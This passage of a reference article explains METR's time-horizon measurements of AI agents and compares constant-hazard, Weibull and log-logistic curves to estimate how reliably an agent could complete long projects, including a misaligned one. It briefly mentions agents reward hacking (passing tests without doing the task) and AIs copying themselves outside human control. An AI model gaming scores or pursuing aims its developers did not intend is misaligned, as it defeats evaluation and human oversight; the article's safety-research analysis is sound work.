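# How AI agents' success falls with task length, and how reliable a dangerous agent would need to be

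## How agent success is measured against task length

An AI agent is an AI model together with the tools and software that let it act over many steps, such as running a command, reading the result, editing a file and trying again. Agents succeed less often as tasks get longer. This matters for AI safety because many of the harms that researchers fear from AI would take long, complicated work to cause. An agent that completes a task that takes a skilled person a full day, but only one time in a hundred, might be considered harmless because it almost always fails, or dangerous because a hundred copies could each try once.

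How reliable a dangerous agent would need to be depends on how many attempts it gets, how similar the attempts are, the consequences of failure, and whether the agent would choose to try at odds like one in a hundred. It also depends on what such a figure means and how anyone could know it. The best-known measurements of agent success against task length come from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes METR's method and gives a safety reason for it. A sufficiently capable AI could develop weapons of mass destruction on its own, or copy itself and adapt outside human control, so developers need measurements of how capable their systems are becoming.

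In this method, "task length" means the time a skilled human needs for the task, not the time the agent spends on it.

### METR's procedure

METR begins by timing people. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agent. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's length. (A geometric mean multiplies the n times together and takes the nth root, so one very slow attempt pulls it up less than it would pull up an ordinary average.)

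The agent then attempts each task in six independent runs, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Each run has a limit on time and on tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. A program scores the result. Reviewers also look for reward hacks, runs in which the agent earned a passing score without doing the assigned task, and correct those scores.

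Finally METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of task length. On a logarithmic scale the step from one minute to two counts the same as the step from four hours to eight. The length at which this success curve crosses one half is the agent's 50 percent time horizon. The curve has the form

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where S(t) is the chance of success on a task of length t, h is the 50 percent time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls. When t equals h the fraction is one half, whatever β may be. Take an agent with a horizon of 60 minutes and a β of 1. On a four-hour task t/h is 4, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + 4), or 20 percent. With a β of 2 it would be 1/(1 + 16), about 6 percent.

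Statisticians call this a log-logistic curve. The odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) fall by the same factor, 2 to the power β, each time task length doubles. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the same curve as a straight line, with the log-odds equal to a constant minus a slope times log₂(t). Dividing their slope by the natural logarithm of 2 gives the β used here. The 80 percent time horizon is the task length at which the same curve falls to 80 percent, and it is several times shorter than the 50 percent horizon.

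Under the same formula, agents that succeed on 1 percent of attempts at a day-long task can have very different 50 percent horizons, depending on β. A success rate of 1 percent means that (t/h)^β equals 99. For an eight-hour working day, the horizon is about five minutes if β is 1. If β is 2, it is about 48 minutes, and the agent is much more useful on short tasks. A stronger agent's success falls to 1 percent only on much longer tasks. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which the AI developer Anthropic released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. With a β of 1, its success would fall to 1 percent at around 1,200 hours, or some seven months of full-time human work. This figure is an extrapolation from the formula, since the longest task in METR's first suite took about 30 hours.

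### Runs, tasks and repeated attempts

According to METR, an agent with a 50 percent success rate falls somewhere between having an even chance on every task and always solving half of the tasks while never solving the rest. METR's example is GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third of the tasks, failed in every run on another third, and had mixed results on the remaining third. Tasks that take humans equally long can therefore differ a great deal in difficulty for the agent, which is called "task heterogeneity" in the rest of this reference.

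Heterogeneity changes what repetition can do, and two standard quantities make the point. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs of the same task succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k runs succeed. If each run has the same chance p, independently of the others, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k$$

If each run independently has a 1 percent chance of success (p), a hundred runs give a 63 percent chance of at least one success, and the chance of succeeding twice in a row is one in ten thousand. An agent that always succeeds at one of a hundred day-long tasks and never at the other 99 also averages 1 percent, but a hundred runs at any of those 99 would produce no successes. One of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models includes a milder form of this effect, allowing the results of repeated runs by the same AI on the same task to be correlated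 even after accounting for the task's difficulty.

Hazard is the rate, per unit of task length, at which runs still on track fail. If a hundred runs are still on track after work that would take a person an hour, and one of them fails during the next minute's worth of human work, the hazard at that point is about 1 percent per minute. METR's scores record only whether a run succeeded, not when it went off course, so anyone estimating hazard from them has to infer it by comparing success on short and long tasks.

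Misaligned pursuit is sustained action by an AI toward an aim that its developers and users did not intend. An attempt is one try at achieving such an aim, which may succeed, fail unnoticed, or fail and be noticed. A campaign is a series of attempts at the same aim, by one AI or by many copies. METR's horizons measure how well agents do assigned work, so they are evidence about whether an attempt would succeed, but not about whether an AI would make one.

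### The task suites

METR's first suite, later named Time Horizon 1.0 (TH1.0), had 170 tasks from three sources. Kwa and colleagues took 97 from HCAST, a collection of software, machine learning, cybersecurity and reasoning problems that run from one minute to about 30 hours. Seven came from RE-Bench, a set of machine learning research problems of eight hours each. They wrote the other 66 themselves, as single steps of one to 30 seconds, such as picking which of four files most likely contains a password. A few examples give a feel for the scale:

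| Task length | What the agent has to do |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia |
| 9 minutes | Find and fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation |
| 56 minutes | Write a script that converts data between two formats, after working out the rules from examples |
| 8 hours | Write custom graphics-processor code that makes a trading simulation about 30 times faster |

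The first results are now dated, but they clearly show success falling with task length. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, the post that accompanied the paper in March 2025, reported that the models of the time succeeded on almost 100 percent of tasks under about four minutes and less than 10 percent of tasks above about four hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best, had a 50 percent horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

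As models improved, METR ran short of tasks that were too hard for them. In January 2026 it released a second suite, TH1.1, with 228 tasks, and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This narrowed the uncertainty for the strongest models, but by May METR had added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with this suite.

A larger revision followed on 20 November 2026. Its main finding was that the capabilities that matter for AI research "are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage in MIT Technology Review, the revision added more open-ended tasks and tasks estimated to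 take people far longer than those in the original suite. In one open-ended task, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The summary also reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially and that models are weaker at judgment than at coding. It gives the doubling time in METR's earlier plot as four months, which is shorter than the seven months in the 2025 paper.

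### What the horizon leaves out

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take humans, not how long the agent works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since many people or many copies of an AI could share them out. A harmful project that splits into independent pieces could likewise be far shorter in METR's sense than the total labour it requires.

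The people whose completion times are used to measure task length also lack context, so they resemble new hires or freelancers more than people who know the project. Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than maintainers to make fixes to METR's own code.

Horizons vary even more between kinds of work. In a list of the paper's limits that METR published about nine months later, one of its main authors put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, partly because models perceive screens poorly. The same author also noted an exception to the general pattern. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate, although price should track the hours of work.

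METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, because a program has to be able to score them, which favours problems with clear right answers. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR's acknowledgement that none of the tasks involve other autonomous agents and that very few are "punishing". These omissions matter a great deal when judging whether an agent could pursue a misaligned goal, since people may be watching for the attempt and a single mistake could end it. Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will replace workers or pose grave risks. That goes too far when applied to the decline in success with task length, which also appears in work that METR did not design. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents succeeded on their own at 46 percent of internal research tasks that take two to four hours, and at 35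 percent of those that take four to eight hours.

Those figures are well below METR's. Agents still failed half of OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks months after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam treats such internal company data as proof that benchmark horizons badly overstate what AI can do on real research. The comparison is rough because the tasks, models and scoring all differ. Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. OpenAI reports a success rate of 79 percent for monitoring training runs and 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. Still, it would be unwise to apply a horizon from METR's suite to messier work without lowering it.

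The human times are uncertain. People typically made about four attempts at each task, and for 29 percent of the tasks in TH1.1 METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's estimate, as Nguyen and Fithian report. METR also excludes failed human attempts, which tends to make tasks look shorter than they are. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that counting those failures would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. Human time also tracks difficulty for AIs unevenly. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty for AIs hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier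 than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours.

The data are thinnest for long tasks. There are few of them, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, points out that their human completion times are more often guesses than measurements. The 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, explains that the model had solved some of the hardest problems in the suite, which left METR with too few failures to set an upper bound.

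Rare successes are even harder to measure. TH1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, which give 186 runs at six runs each. Over those runs, an agent with a true success rate of 1 percent would succeed about twice on average, and it would have a 15 percent chance of never succeeding if the runs were independent. Very high success rates are also hard to measure. METR's list of limits estimates that measuring a 99 percent horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1 percent of them faulty. Estimates of success rates near 1 percent on long tasks therefore depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

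## A constant chance of failure and the half-life model

The simplest assumption about the success curve is that an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, applied this assumption to METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025). He asked how fast the horizon shrinks as the required success rate rises, and why an agent that manages an eight-hour task should struggle with a 16-hour one, which looks like two eight-hour tasks in a row. If the chance of failure is constant, an agent with a 50 percent chance of completing the eight-hour task has only a 25 percent chance of completing the 16-hour one, because it has to get through both halves without failing.

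### Deriving the curve

Suppose a task is a chain of n steps, each of which takes a person δ minutes. The agent fails each step with the same small chance ε, regardless of what came before, and a single failed step ruins the task. The chance of completing all the steps is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Since the task length t is n times δ, this is

$$S(t) = (1-\varepsilon)^{t/\delta}$$

Let h be the task length at which S equals one half, so that (1 − ε) to the power h/δ is 1/2. Writing t/δ as (h/δ) × (t/h) gives

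$$S(t) = \left[(1-\varepsilon)^{h/\delta}\right]^{t/h} = 2^{-t/h}$$

The chance of success halves each time the task gets longer by h, the 50 percent horizon, so h is also a half-life. An agent with a one in a thousand chance of failing each one-minute step has a half-life of about 693 minutes, or 11 and a half hours.

The steps don't have to be equal. Ord points out that under this model it makes no difference how we divide up an hour-long task. The chance of success is the same if we count it as a single block, as six equal parts, or as one part of 20 minutes and 40 parts of a minute each. If S(t) is the chance of succeeding at a task of length t, then S(s + t) = S(s) × S(t), and the only smoothly falling curves with that property are exponential. A hard step can carry more risk than an easy one, as long as it also takes people correspondingly longer.

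The same curve follows from a constant hazard, without dividing the task into steps at all. Call the hazard λ. Of the runs still on track at length t, a fraction λΔ fails over the next short stretch Δ, so S(t + Δ) is about S(t) × (1 − λΔ). As Δ shrinks, this becomes

$$\frac{dS}{dt} = -\lambda S, \qquad S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad h = \frac{\ln 2}{\lambda}$$

A half-life of 12 hours corresponds to a hazard of about 0.1 percent per minute of human work.

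A run that survives the first hour has the same chance of surviving the second. That chance is S(2)/S(1), which equals 2 to the power −1/h. With a 12-hour half-life, a run has a 94 percent chance of surviving each hour it reaches, including the thirtieth. Radioactive atoms behave this way, and Ord remarks that it would be surprising for a reasoning agent to do so. An agent might become less likely to fail as it learns its way around a project, or more likely to fail as its earlier mistakes pile up. A constant hazard requires such effects to be absent or to cancel out, which researchers can check more directly by measuring errors step by step.

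### Why the hazard is per human minute

Human time stands in for the amount of work the agent has to get right. The agent's own running time would be a poor substitute because it also depends on the agent's speed. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 12 human hours and works four times as fast as a person. Its half-life in running time is three hours. Hardware that doubled its speed would cut this to an hour and a half without changing its chance of completing any given task.

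Human minutes are not a uniform unit of difficulty, however. Nguyen and Fithian found that the success rate was nearly flat for tasks of between two and 30 minutes, but under Ord's model with a half-life of one hour, it would drop from 98 to 71 percent. The hazard per human minute therefore can't be the same at all task lengths, even if it is roughly constant over longer ones.

### Horizons at other success rates

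Setting 2 to the power −t/h equal to a required success rate q and solving for t gives the horizon at that rate:

$$t_q = h \times \log_2(1/q)$$

| Required success rate | Horizon as a share of the half-life | Horizon for a 12-hour half-life |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 1 | 12 hours |
| 80 percent | 0.32 | 3 hours 52 minutes |
| 90 percent | 0.15 | 1 hour 49 minutes |
| 99 percent | 0.0145 | 10 minutes |
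| 99.9 percent | 0.00144 | 1 minute |

The 80 percent horizon is about a third of the half-life, because an agent with an 80 percent chance of completing each of three equal stretches of work has a 0.8³, or about 51 percent, chance of completing all three. At high success rates, cutting the permitted failure rate by a factor of ten, as in going from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability, also cuts the horizon by about a factor of ten. Engineers call this adding a "nine" of reliability.

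Under the half-life model, the same agent would succeed on 25 percent of 24-hour tasks, 6 percent of 48-hour tasks and 0.1 percent of 120-hour tasks (three working weeks). Its success rate would fall to 1 percent at about 80 hours, compared with 1,200 hours on METR's log-logistic curve with a β of 1.

Errors in the half-life also matter more as tasks get longer. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20 percent. Under the half-life model, lowering a 12-hour horizon by 20 percent would halve the predicted success rate on a 48-hour task. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, so the agent's predicted chance of completing a 120-hour task, or three weeks of full-time work, ranges from one in 6.5 million to 28 percent. Even if the hazard were exactly constant, we couldn't tell from METR's measurements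 whether the agent could complete a project of that length.

### How well the model fitted

Ord tested the model on METR's first task suite by drawing an exponential curve over METR's charts for six agents. Each chart had bars showing the agent's success rate on tasks of similar length, with a log-logistic curve through them. The exponential fitted some agents better than the log-logistic curve and others worse, and Ord judged the two about equally good overall. He preferred the exponential because it is the simplest survival curve and has one adjustable number instead of two. The comparison was informal, and he called for a proper statistical test.

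Ord also checked the ratio between horizons. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR had estimated a 50 percent horizon of 59 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. The half-life model predicts 0.32, which he considered close enough given the noise. This is weak support. The two horizons are not fully independent, as METR (2026) notes, because both come from the same two-parameter curve. The discrepancy also appears in more than one AI model. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of METR's paper, gives 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them only 3.1 times shorter.

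The half-life model predicts success poorly on the longest tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a 50 percent horizon of 110 minutes, so a constant hazard predicts about 5 percent success on eight-hour tasks. Kwa and colleagues report that it succeeded on 40 percent of its attempts at the seven eight-hour problems in RE-Bench. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predicted rate was less than 1 percent and the actual rate was 4 percent. Both predictions were too low, but seven machine learning problems are a small and unusual sample, so these results can't establish the shape of the curve.

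Ord saw further support for a constant hazard in the pace of improvement. In the version of the paper he used, the 50 percent horizon had doubled every 212 days and the 80 percent horizon every 213, and if a constant hazard halves every seven months, every horizon doubles every seven months. In a paragraph he added to the copy on his website, Ord also claims that cutting the hazard by some factor at every point lengthens all horizons by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve. That is true only when the hazard is constant. On a log-logistic curve with a β of 1, halving the hazard everywhere would triple the 50 percent horizon and multiply the 80 percent horizon by 2.25. The matching doubling times suggest that the success curve has kept its shape while stretching towards longer tasks, but a curve of any shape can stretch like that, so they are not evidence for a constant hazard in particular.

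### The human curve

METR had also plotted its human testers' success rate, which fell more slowly with task length than it would under a constant hazard. The testers completed about half of the tasks that take an hour and a half. With a constant hazard, their success rate would have fallen to 25 percent at three hours, 12.5 percent at six and about 6 percent at 12, but it was still above 20 percent at 12 hours.

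Ord suggests that people may be better than AI agents at going back and fixing mistakes in their work. If so, he argues, this is a notable inefficiency in current agents. But he also offers a more mundane explanation: the human curve combines people of different ability. Even if each person had a constant hazard, the weaker ones would account for most of the failures on shorter tasks, and the stronger ones for most of the successes on long tasks.

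METR's payment scheme is another reason for caution. Testers could spend up to eight hours on a task, so Kwa and colleagues expected a human horizon of around eight hours, but the measured horizon was one and a half. They think this figure is artificially low because testers could earn more by guessing quickly or giving up early and moving on to another task. The human curve therefore partly reflects when testers chose to stop, which has little to do with how errors accumulate over a long task.

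### Averaging over different tasks

Each agent has its own curve, so differences in ability can't distort the AI results in the same way. But Ord notes in a footnote that differences between tasks can, because averaging over tasks with different hazards makes the hazard seem to decline even if it is constant within every task.

For example, suppose that half of the tasks at every length are hard, with a 50 percent chance of failure per hour, and the other half are easy, with a 10 percent chance. The agent would succeed on 70 percent of one-hour tasks, 53 percent of two-hour tasks and 43 percent of three-hour tasks. Someone who treated all tasks as alike would infer that 30 percent of runs fail in the first hour, 24 percent of the remainder in the second and 19 percent in the third. By the tenth hour the apparent failure rate would be close to 10 percent, because nearly all the successes would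 come from the easy tasks, even though the hourly chance of failure on each task stays the same.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, generalizes this point by proving that a suitable mixture of constant hazards exactly produces any log-logistic curve with a β of 1 or less. β is in this range whenever the 80 percent horizon is at most a quarter of the 50 percent horizon, which is true across the whole range that Kwa and colleagues report. Their results rule out a single half-life shared by all tasks, but still allow each task to have its own.

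Repeated runs can test that weaker claim. With a constant hazard, succeeding twice on a task of length t is as hard as succeeding once on a task of length 2t, since doubling the length squares the chance of success. The same holds for success rates averaged over tasks with different hazards, provided that runs are independent and the mix of hazards is the same at every length. In METR's data, Zhao found that for the strongest models two successes were typically only as hard as one success on a task 1.3 to 1.4 times as long. That suggests that the hazard rises during a task, or that the difficulty of tasks for the agent grows faster than the time they take people. The finding is fragile, because in the newer suite it disappeared when Zhao kept only the tasks that METR had timed with people.

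All of these analyses share a more basic weakness, which is that they assume a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. They need this assumption to treat the success curve as a survival curve, because METR never runs the same task at two lengths.

Ord claimed only that the hazard seemed roughly constant and that the data did not yet justify a more complicated model. He left open whether the model would hold on other kinds of tasks, and he proposed it partly as a baseline for measuring departures. He has since changed his mind about METR's suite, concluding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026) that agents probably do better on tasks beyond their 50 percent horizon than the half-life model predicts.

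### What a constant hazard would mean for misaligned pursuit

If the model were right, an agent would have almost no chance of completing a misaligned project much longer than its half-life. With a half-life of 12 hours, it would complete a project that takes a person a month of full-time work (167 hours) about once in 15,000 attempts. Even an attempt that was still on track after the first 100 hours of that work would have only a 2 percent chance of completing the remaining 67.

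These odds would improve quickly, though. Doubling the half-life replaces the chance of success with its square root, which is a large increase when the chance is small. On a 120-hour project, an agent with a 12-hour half-life succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. With a half-life of 24 hours it succeeds 3 percent of the time, with 48 hours 18 percent, and with 96 hours 42 percent. Those three doublings would take 21 months if the horizon doubles every seven months, and a year if it doubles every four, so a developer could not rely on the 0.1 percent figure for long.

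Assuming the horizon doubles every seven months, Ord calculates that the 80 percent horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50 percent horizon does. The lag is about two years for the 90 percent horizon, four for the 99 percent horizon and six for the 99.9 percent horizon, and each further nine adds roughly two more years. If the horizon doubles every four months instead, each further nine adds a little over one year.

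When an AI becomes dangerous therefore depends heavily on how often it needs to succeed. An agent would have a 1 percent chance of completing the 120-hour project once its half-life reached 18 hours. To complete it 99 percent of the time, it would need a half-life of about 8,300 hours, or four years of full-time human work. Going from the first half-life to the second would take nearly nine doublings, or about five years at the slower pace and three at the faster one.

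## Why success on very long tasks falls more slowly than the half-life model predicts

Agents complete more long tasks than a constant hazard rate predicts. One possible reason is that an agent becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task. Another is that tasks differ in how well they suit the agent, so it completes the long ones that suit it and fails at the rest. Either could produce the same success curve. The difference matters for an agent pursuing a misaligned goal, because if tasks vary widely in how well they suit the agent, its chance of achieving a particular goal could be far above or below its average for projects of that length.

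### Curves with a slower decline

Ord gave up the constant hazard because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a Weibull curve to METR's data in January 2026. With h as the 50 percent horizon, the curve is

$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{\kappa}}$$

and its hazard at length t is

$$\frac{\kappa \ln 2}{h}\left(\frac{t}{h}\right)^{\kappa-1}$$

When κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve matches the half-life model. The hazard falls with length if κ is below 1, so with a κ of 0.6, the hazard at ten hours is about 40 percent of its level at one hour.

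Zhao gives Hamilton's estimates of κ as about 0.37 for humans and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the strongest AI models. Ord, describing the same results, puts most models at around 0.6. Ord changed his mind because the estimate was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, since a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the simpler one.

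Ord also noticed that κ had hardly changed as models improved. The improvement had come from changes in the curve's other parameter, which lower the hazard by the same factor at all task lengths. He was puzzled that Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50 percent horizon but an ordinary 80 percent horizon. An unusually low κ would produce this pattern, but the model's estimated κ was similar to that of other models. He suspects that the data for any single model are too noisy to explain the discrepancy.

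METR's log-logistic curve falls even more slowly on long tasks than a Weibull curve does. Suppose an agent succeeds on 10 percent of tasks of some length. Under a constant hazard, doubling the length squares the chance of success, which gives 1 percent. On a Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6, doubling the length raises the chance to the power 1.5, which gives 3 percent. On a log-logistic curve with a β of 0.8, it divides the odds by 1.74, which gives 6 percent. Doubling the length again gives 0.01 percent under a constant hazard, 0.5 percent on the Weibull curve and 3.5 percent on the log-logistic curve.

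| Task length | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Log-logistic, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times the 50 percent horizon | 25 percent | 35 percent | 36 percent |
| 10 times | 0.1 percent | 6 percent | 14 percent |
| 100 times | effectively zero | 0.002 percent | 2.5 percent |

These success rates are calculated from the three formulas. For today's strongest agents, the rows for 10 and 100 times the horizon are pure extrapolation. Testing those rows for an agent with a 12-hour horizon would require tasks that take a human 120 and 1,200 hours, or three weeks and seven months of full-time work.

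A β of 0.8 is typical of METR's data. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 in log-odds per doubling of task length, which corresponds to a β of 0.87. Zhao's estimates for the ten strongest models in TH1.1 average about 0.8 and range from 0.61 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 1.01 for Gemini 3 Pro. At 100 times the horizon, the lowest β would mean a success rate of 6 percent and the highest 1 percent. Much of that spread may be noise, since Nguyen and Fithian found that giving all AIs the same slope predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures than fitting a slope to each AI.

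The value of κ makes a bigger difference. With a κ of 0.9, at the top of Hamilton's range, the Weibull success rate at ten times the horizon drops from 6 percent to 0.4 percent. With the human κ of 0.37, it would be 20 percent, and at 100 times the horizon it would still be 2 percent. Ord concludes that on very long tasks people would do better than an AI with the same 50 percent horizon, and on very short ones they would do worse. The human value is the less trustworthy of the two, because it comes from pooled data on testers who differed in ability and could choose when to give up.

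### When a first rare success becomes likely

The choice of curve strongly affects the predicted date when an agent can first complete a long task once in a hundred attempts. To succeed that often on a 120-hour project, an agent needs a 50 percent horizon of 18 hours under the half-life model, about five hours under the Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6, and only 23 minutes under the log-logistic curve with a β of 0.8. The horizon must double five and a half times to grow from 23 minutes to 18 hours, which would take a little under two years if it doubles every four months and a little over three years if it doubles every seven.

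The 23-minute figure is hard to believe. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizon was about 50 minutes in early 2025, so the log-logistic curve implies that the model could complete roughly one in 50 software projects that take a person three weeks. Nobody has ruled this out, since METR's suite has no tasks that long, but such a high predicted success rate is a reason to doubt that the curve holds at that length.

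If success falls slowly as tasks get longer, it also rises slowly as agents improve. Doubling an agent's 12-hour horizon three times would raise its success rate on the 120-hour project from 0.1 to 42 percent under the half-life model, but only from 14 to 46 percent on the log-logistic curve. The half-life model implies a long period of near-total safety followed by a rapid rise in success. On the log-logistic curve, occasional successes begin much earlier and become common gradually, so a developer might see some before the agent was reliable.

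Errors in the estimated horizon change predicted success less on the flatter curves. METR says that its error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for recent models. A project at ten times an agent's estimated horizon might therefore be at five or 20 times its true horizon. Under a constant hazard, the agent would succeed 3 percent of the time at five times its horizon and one time in a million at 20 times. The corresponding rates are 16 and 1.5 percent on the Weibull curve, and 22 and 8 percent on the log-logistic curve.

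### How little the data constrain very long tasks

Ord reports that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull curve in Hamilton's comparison. He still slightly favours the Weibull curve because he finds it more plausible before looking at the data, but he says the data don't show which is right. The curves also differ on very short tasks, where he puts the Weibull 99 percent horizon at a twentieth of the log-logistic one.

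METR's tasks are too short to show where the Weibull and log-logistic curves diverge. Nguyen and Fithian put the longest task at about 30 hours, which is two and a half times the horizon of an agent with a 12-hour horizon. At that length, the predicted success rate is 18 percent under a constant hazard, 30 percent on the Weibull curve and 32 percent on the log-logistic curve. Telling 30 percent from 32 percent would take roughly 1,500 independent tasks of that length, and TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

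Results on the seven RE-Bench problems don't help in choosing between the slower-falling curves. For OpenAI's o3, the Weibull and log-logistic curves predict success rates of 19 and 24 percent on these eight-hour tasks, below the actual rate of 40 percent. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they predict 9 and 16 percent, above the actual rate of 4 percent.

Weaker agents should make a better test, because the suite extends much further past their horizons. Nguyen and Fithian give GPT-4 a horizon of about four minutes, so a task of six hours and 40 minutes is 100 times as long. GPT-4 would complete 2.5 percent of such tasks on the log-logistic curve and almost none on the Weibull curve. But a handful of successes could also come from tasks whose recorded human times are too long.

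Mistakes in the task lengths are likely. Replying to *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's results, a statistician who works with METR said that only about five of the 30 longest tasks had measured human completion times, and the rest had estimates. The statistician also recalled hearing that, where METR had both, only about 60 percent of estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. If a task labelled as 20 hours really takes people five, agents will complete it more often than they would a true 20-hour task, which makes the curve look flatter. A METR researcher in the same discussion agreed that correcting for noisy human times would steepen the fitted curves. Some of the slow decline may therefore be measurement error.

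The curve may also change shape beyond the longest tasks. Over most of the current range, difficulty for AIs rises roughly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, but Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that this will continue. Difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes, and they warn that there could be another flat stretch, or an unusually steep one, among tasks that take days or weeks. If month-long projects were barely harder for an AI than two-day ones, an agent that mastered the two-day projects would be close to completing the longer ones too. If the stretch were steep, success could fall faster than any of the three curves predicts.

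### How the hazard can appear to fall when no run becomes safer

Suppose an agent always solves half of the tasks of a certain length and never solves the other half. If it attempts a random task twice, both runs succeed 50 percent of the time, because the second run always has the same result as the first. If the agent instead had a 50 percent chance of solving every task on each run, both runs would succeed only 25 percent of the time. METR's curve would show 50 percent in both cases, because it records only the average success rate at each length.

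The same ambiguity affects any estimate of how the hazard changes, because a mix of easy and hard tasks can make a constant hazard look like a falling one. Zhao simulated such a mix, giving each task its own constant hazard. A Weibull curve fitted to the results had a κ of 0.53, which would normally indicate a falling hazard and is lower than Hamilton's estimates for the strongest AI models.

Real tasks of the same length differ a great deal in difficulty. METR ran each AI on each task repeatedly. If the runs were independent and each had the success rate that the fitted curve gives for the task's length, about 60 percent of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent were.

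They attribute some of this agreement to the task and some to the particular pairing of AI and task. In their fuller model, a task's difficulty has three parts: the typical difficulty for its length, a part shared with related tasks (which form 79 families in METR's suite), and a part of its own. Even after accounting for all three, repeated runs by one AI on one task agree more than expected, since an AI can be unusually good or bad at a particular problem.

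Using a similar model, Moss reports that a sizeable share of tasks are as hard for AIs as typical tasks 22 times as long. This probably exaggerates how much tasks differ in difficulty, because Moss treats the recorded human times as exact, and any error in them therefore counts as a difference in difficulty.

An agent can succeed on one run of a task and fail on another, so tasks don't divide neatly into those it always solves and those it never does. Cotra notes that, of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite estimated to take humans more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once but only four reliably. It therefore had mixed results on about half of them. Success must also depend on something that varies from run to run, whether chance or an early decision that sends the work in a good or bad direction.

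### What the success curve rules out

Zhao works out exactly how much the curve reveals about individual tasks. Suppose that an agent's chance of completing a particular task is

$$p = 2^{-Z\,t^{c}}$$

where Z is how difficult the task is for the agent and c describes how the hazard changes within the task. A c below 1 means that the hazard falls as a run proceeds, and a c above 1 means that it rises. Z varies from task to task, but Zhao assumes that its distribution is the same at every length. The success curve is the average of p over all tasks of length t.

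In this model, a log-logistic curve with slope β is possible if and only if c is at least β, and a Weibull curve with shape κ is possible if and only if c is at least κ. With a β of 0.8, c could be 0.8, 1, 2 or 10, given a suitable spread of difficulty. Zhao's result therefore limits how quickly the hazard can fall within a task, but not how quickly it can rise. Hamilton's κ of 0.6 rules out a within-task hazard that falls faster than the one his curve implies, but it isn't evidence that the hazard falls at all.

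A β above 1 would be more informative, because it would require a rising hazard. Zhao's estimates in METR's first suite are 1.07 for o3 and 1.11 for GPT-5. In TH1.1, however, they are about 0.9 and 0.8, so the slope alone isn't enough evidence of a rising hazard.

### What repeated runs add

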